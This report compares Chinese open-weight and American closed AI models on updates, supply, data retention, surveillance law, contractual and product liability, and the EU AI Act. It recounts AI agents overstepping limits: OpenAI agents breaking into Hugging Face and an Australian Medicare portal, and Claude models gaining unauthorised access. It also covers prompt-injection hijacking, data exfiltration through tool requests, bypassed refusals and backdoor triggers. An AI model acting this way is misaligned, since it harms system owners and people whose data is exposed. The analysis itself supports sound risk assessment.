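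Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, uses this case to argue against classifying models as safe or dangerous by country. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but he argues that if the United States had banned them, an American company under attack would have had only the tools that had already failed it. His argument is good but limited, because Hugging Face needed a capable model whose filters it controlled, and an American open-weight model of the same quality would presumably have worked just as well.

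CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would readily build working exploits, which helps attackers as well as defenders. A developer that hosts its own model has to apply the same filters to all the users it can't tell apart, and Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters broad, knowing that they would block many harmless requests. An adopter with the weights can choose different filters for different users. It might run GLM-5.2 without filters on an isolated machine for its security team and put strict filters on the version its customers use.

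### Repairs do not arrive by themselves

A provider that can change a model remotely can also fix it. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within four days for all users, including those who hadn't noticed a problem. Anthropic blocked the Amazon technique for every customer at once. Nobody can remotely fix weights that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek cannot update the copies of R1 that people have taken since January 2025, and it probably doesn't know who has most of them. A company still running that version has the model whose refusals Cisco bypassed on every attempt, unless it has added its own filters.

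The adopter therefore takes over work that a closed developer does out of its customers' sight. It has to learn of faults that researchers find, check whether its version has them, and then retrain the model, filter its output or replace it. DoorDash thought that it might need six months to replace one of its Chinese models. The software that runs the model also needs security updates, and each update can change the answers slightly, as can compressing the weights. An adopter that wants its old test results to stay valid has to record the prompt, the software version and the compression along with the hash.

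An adopter that runs an open-weight model itself also takes on the risk seen with Grok, because someone on its own staff can edit the system prompt and the adopter will have to answer for a bad edit. Running the model itself is an improvement only if the adopter controls changes better than xAI did, and many small companies don't. One advantage of a closed model is that thousands of other customers use the same system and may notice a fault first.

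I expect the trade to be worth making for an adopter with competent staff where stability matters more than speed, as in a process that somebody has to certify. A developer's four-day repair is very valuable to a company with two programmers and no security team.

### The next version may not come

An adopter can keep the model files it already has, but the developer and the developer's government decide whether it can get later versions. Both were becoming more restrictive in autumn 2026. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Alibaba had released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, so users could no longer download and customise the full version. Companies such as Airbnb that built their products on Qwen can keep using the versions they have or switch to another model family.

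In October, China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft ban on exporting AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Large language models that officials judge to be "world-leading" could also face restrictions on use abroad. Nobody yet knew which models the proposal would cover, but Chinese developers were already adjusting. Tencent cut back the offensive cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Such models are harder to misuse but may be less helpful to a company analyzing an attacker's code, although Ding and Anderson report that their defensive abilities have improved.

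Uren predicted in July that the supply of strong open-weight models would dry up because neither government would tolerate it for long. American officials were then threatening Moonshot with sanctions over its alleged copying of American models. The commercial motive for openness may not last either. Uren cites a Z.ai product director who said in late 2025 that it was necessary to be open "right now" so that people would use Chinese models. Once a developer has users, it has less reason to give its best models away. But Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, and an adopter can switch to another open-weight family much more easily than it can build a model.

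Developers can also keep publishing weights but ask more of the companies that profit most from them. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 lets anybody use the model, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the model's name. Meta's Llama licence goes further and requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to ask for permission. Such terms apply to a particular version, so an adopter can keep using an old version under the licence it accepted, but will face any stricter terms when it wants to upgrade.

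## Where the adopter's data goes

Owning a copy of the weights lets an adopter decide when its model changes, but who sees the text sent to the model depends on whose computers it runs on. An ordinary host must have a request in readable form to answer it, so it can read everything it processes, if only for a few seconds. Hosts differ in whether they keep the text, whom they let look at it, and which governments can order them to hand it over.

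Suppose a company plans to buy a competitor, and its lawyer wants a model to summarise the draft offer. The draft would be valuable to the competitor, to rival bidders and perhaps to a foreign government. She could paste it into DeepSeek's own app or send it to a closed American model through an API. She could also run DeepSeek's weights, either on a server rented from an American or European company or on a machine with no network connection.

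### DeepSeek's own service

DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores users' personal data in China. It keeps what they type for as long as they have an account, or longer if it believes it has a legitimate business reason, such as improving its services. It also uses the data to train its models. A draft that a user types in could therefore sit on a Chinese server for years, where DeepSeek's staff could read it, and parts of it might end up in the weights of a later model that anybody can download.

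DeepSeek may also share data with law enforcement and other public authorities when it believes in good faith that this is necessary. Such clauses are common, and OpenAI and Anthropic make exceptions for legal requirements too, but they answer to different authorities than DeepSeek does.

According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, foreign firms usually collect Europeans' data through a European office and then export it, whereas DeepSeek's European users send theirs straight to the company in China. DeepSeek didn't mention where its servers were in its first European policy, from December 2024.

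According to Fortune (2025), security researchers deciphered a heavily disguised script on the login page of DeepSeek's website and found links to computers belonging to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that the United States has barred from operating there. The script could have sent China Mobile some users' login details. The finding does not show that any data was sent, and it concerns login details rather than prompts.

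Some people use DeepSeek without knowing it, through another company's product that calls DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek's policy doesn't cover these users and leaves it to the other company to tell them where their data goes.

### The same weights on a rented server

If the lawyer's company rents a server from someone else and runs DeepSeek's weights there, DeepSeek never receives the draft. Airbnb uses Qwen this way. The host can read the draft and keep it for as long as its terms allow.

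Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, rents out many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the models whose traffic AWS stores to look for misuse. The list consists of OpenAI's closed models, for which AWS keeps only the requests that an automated filter flags, and Anthropic's Fable models, for which it keeps everything. No Chinese model is on the list, and AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b. An adopter running Chinese weights on Bedrock can therefore expect AWS to keep nothing for this purpose. AWS may still keep answers for the customer's convenience, because one of Bedrock's interfaces stores them by default. AWS's *Data retention* says a customer can prevent this by choosing the mode called "none".

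On the same American cloud, a Chinese open-weight model can leave fewer traces of what an adopter submits than the strongest American closed models. The developer of a closed model can make logging a condition of supplying it, whereas DeepSeek can't withhold weights it has already published. The drawback is weaker monitoring. If someone steals the adopter's access key, nobody may notice the unusual requests until the bill arrives.

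Other hosts set their own terms. A service like OpenRouter adds another company that handles the text. It may also pass a request for a DeepSeek model to DeepSeek itself, unless the adopter restricts which hosts it can use.

### A deletion promise and a court order

A closed American model comes with a contract that limits what its developer may do with the adopter's data. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally deletes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days and doesn't train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI makes an exception to deletion for data the law requires it to keep, and in 2025 that exception overrode this policy for most of its users.

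The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, claiming in part that OpenAI's models can reproduce the newspaper's articles. Logs of the models' answers are evidence for that claim. On 13 May 2025 the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted by Willison. Those logs would include the summary of the draft offer, even if the lawyer had deleted the chat. Days later the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

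The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without a zero-retention contract. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. The exempt customers were mostly large organisations that had negotiated terms, so a small law firm with an ordinary API key was more exposed than a bank with a zero-retention contract.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving the output of accounts linked to about 90 website domains that the news publishers had named, wherever the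 users were. One of the domains belongs to the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper.

OpenAI stated that October that only a small legal and security team could open the stored data, and that nobody outside the company would receive it "at this time". By then, European users' deleted chats had been stored for up to four and a half months before OpenAI was free to delete them, and American users' deleted chats remained in storage. OpenAI had kept the chats because of a private lawsuit to which the users were not parties, and no government had asked it to do so.

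### What "zero retention" covers

Customers with zero-retention contracts were unaffected by the preservation order because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to keep. That is the best evidence that such contracts are worth having, but they cover less than their name suggests.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines zero data retention as not storing prompts or responses on disk after the response has been returned. The text still passes through Anthropic's computers, where automated filters check it. If a filter flags the conversation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, and it also keeps whatever the law requires. OpenAI's version has an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report.

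A customer can also use something the contract doesn't cover without noticing. Anthropic's zero-retention contract covers an organisation's use of the API, but not the consumer apps, the test page in Anthropic's developer console or Claude for Excel. Even within the API, some features have to store data to work. Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days, data from its code-running tool for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or somebody deletes them. It does not stop zero-retention customers from using these features, so if a programmer at the lawyer's company uploads the draft as a file instead of including it in the request, Anthropic stores it.

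A customer can't see whether the developer has deleted the customer's data. It has to rely on the contract, on auditors and on the developer's wish to keep its customers, much as it relies on the developer's account of how the model was trained.

### Thirty days for the strongest models

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it stopped routinely offering zero retention for its most capable models. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed these as versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. Anthropic requires prompts and answers to be stored for at least 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Customers who want no storage can keep using older models such as Opus 4.8.

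Anthropic stores conversations with its Covered Models because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and each looks harmless alone. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled procedure, for instance after a filter flags it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic does not use the data for training without permission. These are Anthropic's own assurances, but they are specific enough for a customer to hold the company to them.

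The rule caused the most trouble for companies that bought Claude through Bedrock, because until then AWS had never passed their prompts to the models' developers. To use Fable 5 they had to switch on a setting that allowed AWS to send prompts and answers to Anthropic for 30 days' storage and human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that AWS gave customers' security teams no advance notice. Hospitals that had signed with AWS the health-data agreement required by American law had to ask whether they now needed one with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, wrote that the change reduced Bedrock to "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

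Three days later, the US government's order took Fable 5 off the market, and AWS has since changed the terms. AWS now keeps Fable prompts within its own systems for up to 30 days, has its own staff do any human review, and does not share the text with Anthropic. Adopters need to check the product's name, though, because Anthropic processes the data on a separate service called Claude Platform on AWS and on Microsoft's Foundry.

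OpenAI used the complaints to its advantage by promising, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), to keep zero retention for its strongest models. It also previewed a system that looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI receives only a signal giving the type and severity of a suspected problem.

Anthropic then announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer stores the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, Anthropic's software scans the logs, and any alarm goes to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without data retention for their internal business applications. On Bedrock, this exemption ends on 31 December 2026. Both systems were new in autumn 2026, and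 their benefits depend on the adopter having staff who can manage keys and investigate alarms.

### Which government can demand the draft

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies and citizens to help with state intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret. The law does not require a judge to approve requests for help. DeepSeek would have to comply with a request for the adopter's draft if it were on DeepSeek's servers, but it has nothing to hand over if the draft is on an AWS server.

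Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, service providers subject to American jurisdiction that store or process other people's communications must produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if it is stored outside the United States. The authorities still need ordinary legal process. For the content of communications, that generally means a warrant, which a judge issues only on probable cause to believe that it will turn up evidence of a crime.

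Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States and requires American service providers to help. A special court approves the programme's rules once a year, but no judge approves the individual targets, who number in the hundreds of thousands annually (McDaniel 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The legal definition of a provider is broad and probably includes a company that processes customers' text on its own computers.

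Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree on renewing it. Collection continues under the court's latest approval, which remains in effect, and companies must still comply. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* gives 17 March 2027 as the end of that approval.

For an American company, the CLOUD Act changes little. Prosecutors could already get a warrant for data stored in the United States, or demand it from the company itself. If the company uses an outside host, it may not find out about a warrant, because a court can forbid the host to tell its customer. Agencies cannot use Section 702 to target Americans, but they can collect Americans' messages to foreign targets, and the FBI can search what was collected. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* describes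 a March 2026 ruling in which the court reportedly objected to how analysts searched Americans' messages.

A lawyer in Lisbon is exposed to both American laws. Under section 702, the agencies can target her without an individual warrant if they think her messages contain foreign intelligence, which might include messages about a takeover in the defence or energy industry. Choosing an American company's data centre in Frankfurt doesn't help, because the CLOUD Act depends on who controls the data. The Act can also put the host under conflicting legal obligations, since under EU data-protection law a foreign court's order is not by itself a sufficient ground for handing over personal data. InfoQ reports that Farris made the same point about the prompts that Anthropic stores. A zero-retention contract reduces the amount of stored data that can be collected, but section 702 also covers messages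 as they arrive.

Using a European host with no American parent removes most of the adopter's exposure to the US government, though not to the host's own government. The same reasoning applies to China, whose laws would still bind Alibaba if it ran the data centre in Frankfurt.

The table shows whose legal demands could reach the draft. Any intelligence service can also try to break in, whatever the law.

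| Where the draft is | Company in Ohio | Company in Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or API | China | China |
| Open weights on an American company's server, in any country | United States, by warrant | United States, by warrant or under section 702; the country where the server stands |
| Open weights on a European company's server | The host's country; the United States, by ordering the company itself | The host's country; Portugal |
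| Open weights on the company's own offline machine | United States, by ordering the company itself | Portugal, by ordering the company itself |
| American closed model through an API | United States, by warrant | United States, by warrant or under section 702 |

It is hard to say how often either government uses these powers to read prompts. The New York Times order is well documented because American courts publish their orders. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that the Department of Homeland Security gave DeepSeek's Chinese servers as one reason for excluding it, but wrote of what a transfer to Beijing "could" reveal. China doesn't publish its intelligence requests, so the lack of a known case is little evidence that none exists. An American company with trade secrets that interest Beijing still has good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own service, since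 it can get the same weights elsewhere.

### Whether an offline model can leak

If the lawyer runs DeepSeek's weights on a machine with no network connection, nobody outside the company receives the draft, and the company decides how long to keep it. The company's own government can still demand the draft, but only from the company.

Weights run offline cannot leak data themselves, because they cannot open a connection. Ordinary use does not change them, so once the program clears its memory, no trace of the draft remains in the model for the next user to extract. The copies that could leak are in the company's own logs and backups.

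Retraining is an exception. Because models memorise parts of their training data, an adopter that retrains Qwen on its customers' calls may put pieces of those calls into the weights. If the adopter then offers the retrained model as a public chatbot, a persistent user might extract some of those pieces. A developer could in principle have set up the original model to reproduce such material in response to a secret phrase. The retrained weights therefore need the same protection as the data used to retrain them.

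The guarantee gets much weaker when the model has tools. A program around the model watches its output for requests in an agreed format, such as one to fetch a web page, and carries them out. The web address in such a request can carry several hundred characters of the draft to whoever owns the site. Information can also leak without anyone intending harm. If the model looks up the two companies' names together, the search engine's operator learns that somebody is interested in both.

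An outsider can exploit this with hidden instructions. In CAISI's tests, such instructions hijacked DeepSeek's agents far more often than American ones. Limiting the machine to a short list of places it may contact protects the draft, unless the list includes an email server.

Code written by an offline model can leak data once it is installed on a machine connected to the internet. A company might have the model write a website, check that it works and put it online. When CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a website for a Uyghur community group, the code repeatedly let anyone open the administrator's page. A line that sends error reports to an unfamiliar address would be just as easy to overlook. The adopter has to review the code as it would an unknown contractor's work, and block outgoing connections that the program doesn't need.

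Official inquiries, where one would expect to find such evidence, have not shown that open weights send data out by themselves. The House committees did not establish a leak at the three companies they examined. According to ExecutiveGov, Homeland Security's data concerns were DeepSeek's servers, the personal details it collects when people create accounts, and weaknesses in its iPhone app. The department did encourage agencies to monitor outgoing traffic until they had removed DeepSeek's products, which is a sensible precaution with any suspect software. None of this rules out a backdoor that has not yet been triggered.

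The clearest cases of models crossing a boundary on their own involve American closed models with tools. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and on 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both developers were running their own models and had far more expertise than most adopters. A company that connects Kimi K3 to its email and customer database should not assume it will contain the model better than they did.

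## Who is answerable when the model does harm

When a model leaks a customer's file or gives somebody dangerous advice, the adopter will want the developer to bear some of the cost. The adopter may have a claim for money under a contract, injured people who never dealt with the developer may be able to sue it, a regulator may be able to fine it or order it to stop, and customers may leave once they hear what happened. People who prefer domestic models often say that domestic developers are accountable and that the developer of a downloaded Chinese model isn't, but a developer can be exposed to some of these consequences and safe from others.

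### What the contracts promise

A customer of a closed model has a contract, but the developer wrote it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the Services Agreement that OpenAI used from May 2025 both limit what a customer can recover. OpenAI has since changed its agreement, and ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, dates the new version to 1 January 2026. Its entry *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* shows that the new version still excludes indirect losses.

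Chinese developers mostly use standard licences written for ordinary software. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, a few short paragraphs that let anyone do almost anything with the files. Alibaba published its Qwen3 models under the longer Apache 2.0 licence, which also covers patents.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (MIT) | Qwen3 (Apache 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None, "as is" | The service will broadly match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | None, "as is" | None, "as is" |
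| If someone sues the adopter over copyright or other intellectual property | Developer defends the adopter and pays, with exceptions | The same, with exceptions | No help | No help |
| Losses the developer won't cover | Lost profits, revenue, data and other indirect losses | Lost profits and other indirect losses, except after gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of security or confidentiality | All | All, unless the law requires otherwise, as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts |
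| Most the adopter can recover | Fees for the past 12 months, apart from intellectual-property claims | The same, with no limit for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Nothing | Nothing, with the same exception |

The protection against copyright claims is worth having. If a newspaper sues a shop because a closed model reproduced an article on the shop's website, the developer will normally fight the case and pay any judgment. DeepSeek and Alibaba offer nothing similar. The closed developers also promise to keep customers' data confidential, but an adopter that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines doesn't need that promise from DeepSeek.

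The contracts also shift responsibility to the customer. Anthropic makes customers responsible for checking whether an answer suits their purpose, and won't pay for any loss that results when it suspends the service. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer that built a product on the API had to reimburse OpenAI if somebody sued OpenAI over that product. The agreement made an exception for breaches of confidentiality, letting a customer claim lost profits, but the total still couldn't exceed a year's payments.

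Developers also find it hard to enforce licences against users. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids.

### What a capped claim is worth

Suppose an online shop in Ohio pays $5,000 a month for a closed model on terms like Anthropic's and uses it to write software. A flaw in that software lets a thief copy the customer database. The shop spends $300,000 on investigators and customer notices, pays customers $200,000 in settlements, and loses $1.5 million in profits while its site is down, for a total of $2 million.

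The contract excludes the lost profits, which leaves at most $500,000, and the developer might dispute some of that as indirect. The contract also limits recovery to the fees the shop paid over the past year, which were $60,000, or 3 percent of its loss. To get even that, the shop has to show that the developer broke a promise, and the developer never promised that the code would be safe. If the shop has a one-in-four chance of winning, its claim is worth $15,000 before legal costs. Taking the claim to arbitration in San Francisco, where Anthropic's terms send American customers, would probably cost more than that.

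With Qwen, the same shop would recover nothing, so the domestic contract is better by at most $60,000 on a $2 million loss. The standard cap rises with the customer's bill, whatever the size of the harm. Large customers do better because they pay more and can negotiate.

The cap probably wouldn't protect a developer that planted the flaw on purpose. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, doesn't let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In 2025 the state's supreme court applied that rule, in a dispute between two food companies, to clauses that only limit damages. The same principle might defeat the "as is" clause in a Chinese developer's licence. In both cases the shop would have to prove intent, and against the Chinese developer it would also have to find assets that a court could seize.

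Alibaba sells cloud computing in many countries and its shares trade in New York, so a court outside China has more leverage over it than over DeepSeek.

### People who never signed anything

The developer's cap on liability doesn't bind a stranger who gets hurt. In the United States, judges are deciding case by case whether the maker of an AI product is liable to strangers. One mother sued Character Technologies, blaming its chatbot service, Character.AI, for her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the suit proceed, partly on the theory that the service was a defective product.

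European law will become clearer with the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Manufacturers can't contract out of this liability. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data they don't use professionally. Such a law wouldn't help the shop in Ohio, because its losses are commercial.

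Suppose a Portuguese company sells a heating controller with a model inside. One January the model misreads an instruction and shuts off the heating, and the pipes burst. The homeowner can claim against the company, which counts as the manufacturer whichever model it chose. She may also be able to claim against the model's developer, as the manufacturer of a defective component.

With open weights, that second claim could fail under the directive's exception for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive's preamble mentions charging a price and collecting personal data in return as signs of commercial supply, and Alibaba could point out that it does neither for the weights. The homeowner's lawyer could answer that Alibaba gives Qwen away to win customers for its cloud. In late 2025, a Z.ai product director said much the same about his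 own company's openness. The preamble also excludes "information" from the definition of a product and gives the mere source code of software as an example, so a court would have to decide whether a file of weights is software or information. No court has ruled on either point under the new directive.

If Alibaba escapes liability, the heating company is still liable for the defective component it installed. The directive's preamble provides for this when a manufacturer builds non-commercial open-source software into a commercial product. A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market also becomes its manufacturer, so retraining Qwen makes it harder to hold Alibaba liable.

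A closed American model would give the homeowner another solvent company to sue, which matters if the heating company goes bankrupt. It might help the heating company very little. If the homeowner sued OpenAI, terms like those of 2025 would let OpenAI demand the money back from the heating company, since the claim arose from the heating company's product. The adopter pays most of the bill with either kind of model, at least for unintended harm.

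### What the AI Act asks of each developer

Regulators can act without waiting for somebody to be injured. The EU's AI Act sets duties for whoever develops a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. Article 53 requires the developer to:

- keep technical documentation that the authorities can ask to see;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
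- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

The developer of an open-weight model is exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative if the licence allows free use, modification and distribution, and if the weights and information about the model's design and use are public. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence that restricts large users can disqualify a model from the exemption, as Meta's Llama licence probably does.

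The exemption disappears for models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Their developers must test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each active weight and each token of training text. By that rule, a model with 32 billion active weights, like the one that Cursor adapted, would cross the line after about 52 trillion tokens:

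10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (6 × 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 5.2 × 10<sup>13</sup>

Models that use only a small share of their weights at a time can therefore be very large and still stay below the threshold. Outsiders can only estimate how much computing a developer used unless it publishes the figure.

Under the Commission's guidelines on the Act, a company that retrains somebody else's model using more than a third of the computing that went into the original becomes the developer of a new model, with duties that cover what it changed. Airbnb's retraining of Qwen on its support calls is presumably far below that threshold. But if the Chinese base accounted for a quarter of the computing behind Cursor's Composer 2, as Cursor's vice-president said, Cursor's own training used three times as much computing as the base, which is nine times the threshold. Assuming that Composer 2 counts as general-purpose,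 Cursor has to answer to European regulators as a developer, and it can't claim the open-source exemption because it keeps the model closed.

The Act also regulates uses of AI, and those rules are the same whichever country the model comes from. A bank that builds a system to score loan applicants, on Claude or on Qwen, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and will have to meet a provider's duties once those rules apply. But it may have more information about the model if it uses Claude, since Anthropic must give it documentation and Alibaba might be exempt from doing so.

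Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the market. For a closed model, that means switching off an API. With open weights, the order could stop the developer from distributing more copies in Europe, but, as Özcan and colleagues point out, nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

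### Italy and DeepSeek

DeepSeek's app became popular in Europe in January 2025, and the Italian data-protection authority, known as the Garante, asked the company what it did with people's data. DeepSeek's two companies replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. In a press release on 30 January, the Garante called the reply completely insufficient and announced a formal investigation (Italian Data Protection Authority, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Its order barred both companies with immediate effect from processing the personal data of people in Italy through the DeepSeek service (Italian Data Protection Authority, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025).

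DeepSeek's legal position was weak because EU data-protection law covers a company with no European office if it offers goods or services to people in the EU. The Garante relied on that rule against Character Technologies, an American company without an EU office, because its chatbot service was available in Italy and in Italian. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* dates the decision to 3 July 2026, about 20 months after the investigation began. The fine was €158,000, according to *AI*, a report by the Italian news agency Radiocor. Italy therefore applied the same rule to an American company and a Chinese one, and the fine in the American case was too small to be much of a deterrent.

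DeepSeek did respond to Italy's competition authority, which had complained that the company warned users about false answers only with a vague notice that its replies were "for reference only", with no Italian translation. According to Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the authority closed the case on 16 December 2025 in return for commitments that DeepSeek had to carry out within 90 days. DeepSeek promised permanent warnings in Italian on its website and in its conversations, and said it would work on reducing false answers.

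Less than eleven months after denying that it operated in Italy, the company agreed to write notices for its Italian users. The notices took little effort, and the Garante had asked it to account for all its handling of personal data, so this is modest evidence that its attitude had changed. It does suggest that a regulator has some influence over a foreign developer that wants the country's users.

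The Garante's order against DeepSeek covered only data processed "within the DeepSeek service", so a company in Milan that ran R1 on its own server could carry on. That company was responsible for the data it processed, and the Garante could easily take action against it.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's behaviour in Australia tests the other half of the claim, that a company from a friendly country will answer for what its model does. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government later gave parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then broke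 into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 1 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and didn't mention it, according to *Culmea ironiei* from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

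OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the incident minor in terms of privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that he and three ministers also called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate.

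On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, which Altman had declined to attend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes Kwon's admission that the response was "not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anybody, and that he accepted Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. He also told the inquiry that he didn't think OpenAI had used AI to write the email, but would check. Days later Guardian Australia reported that OpenAI had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, though people reviewed the final text.

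OpenAI paid no fine. Australia's federal police told the inquiry that they had opened no criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that telling victims had been voluntary and said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

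In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. It plans legislation, due in 2027, to make reporting compulsory and give a regulator the power to impose significant penalties. It will also consider a new offence for cases where a model does harm and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that executives should face criminal liability because these companies are too rich for fines to hurt them.

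So OpenAI faced no legal consequences, but it acted to protect its standing with the public and the government. It sent a senior executive across the Pacific to apologise, promised immediate notification in future, and told the inquiry that it had substantially increased the share of its computing that goes into making models behave as intended. DeepSeek sent the Garante a letter denying that the law applied. The cases differ, since DeepSeek's was a dispute over privacy paperwork and OpenAI's involved a break-in, but an adopter could reasonably conclude that an American company is more likely to answer to a friendly government.

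Reputation deters harm only if somebody finds out about it. OpenAI looked for such incidents only after its agents' attack on Hugging Face had become public, and for a month afterwards it alone knew about the Australian one. Europe's duty to report serious incidents might not have helped, because it covers models on the market and the model involved was unreleased.

The victims weren't OpenAI's customers either, so no contract covered them. If an Australian company had been running Kimi K3 as an agent and the agent had broken into the portal, investigators would have started with that company. The proposed offence could in theory also apply to Moonshot, as the model's developer, but Australia would need some way to bring Moonshot to court.

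### Pinning a backdoor on somebody

Product liability doesn't depend on who planted a defect or why. Lifting the cap on the Ohio shop's claim or supporting a criminal charge would require proof of intent, which would be the hardest thing to get.

If a researcher finds a phrase that makes a Qwen model write passwords into its answers, Alibaba can still blame an insider or poisoned web text, even if the file's hash matches the one Alibaba published. Zingg and colleagues raise this difficulty.

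Investigators could narrow this down by trying the phrase on earlier Qwen versions and on the raw model that Alibaba published before training it to act as an assistant. If the raw model responds, the poison probably came in with the text used in the first stage of training, and a search of old web pages might find it. If only the assistant responds, the poison came in later, when fewer people had access. That would identify a stage of the work and perhaps a team, but it wouldn't show who was responsible or whether the government had ordered it. In the XZ Utils case, the public record showed exactly which account had added the backdoor, but a year later nobody had publicly established who was behind the account.

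A customer who encounters a backdoor in a closed model has much less evidence than one who encounters it in an open-weight model. She has an odd answer and a record of what she asked, while the company under suspicion holds the old versions, the training data and the logs.

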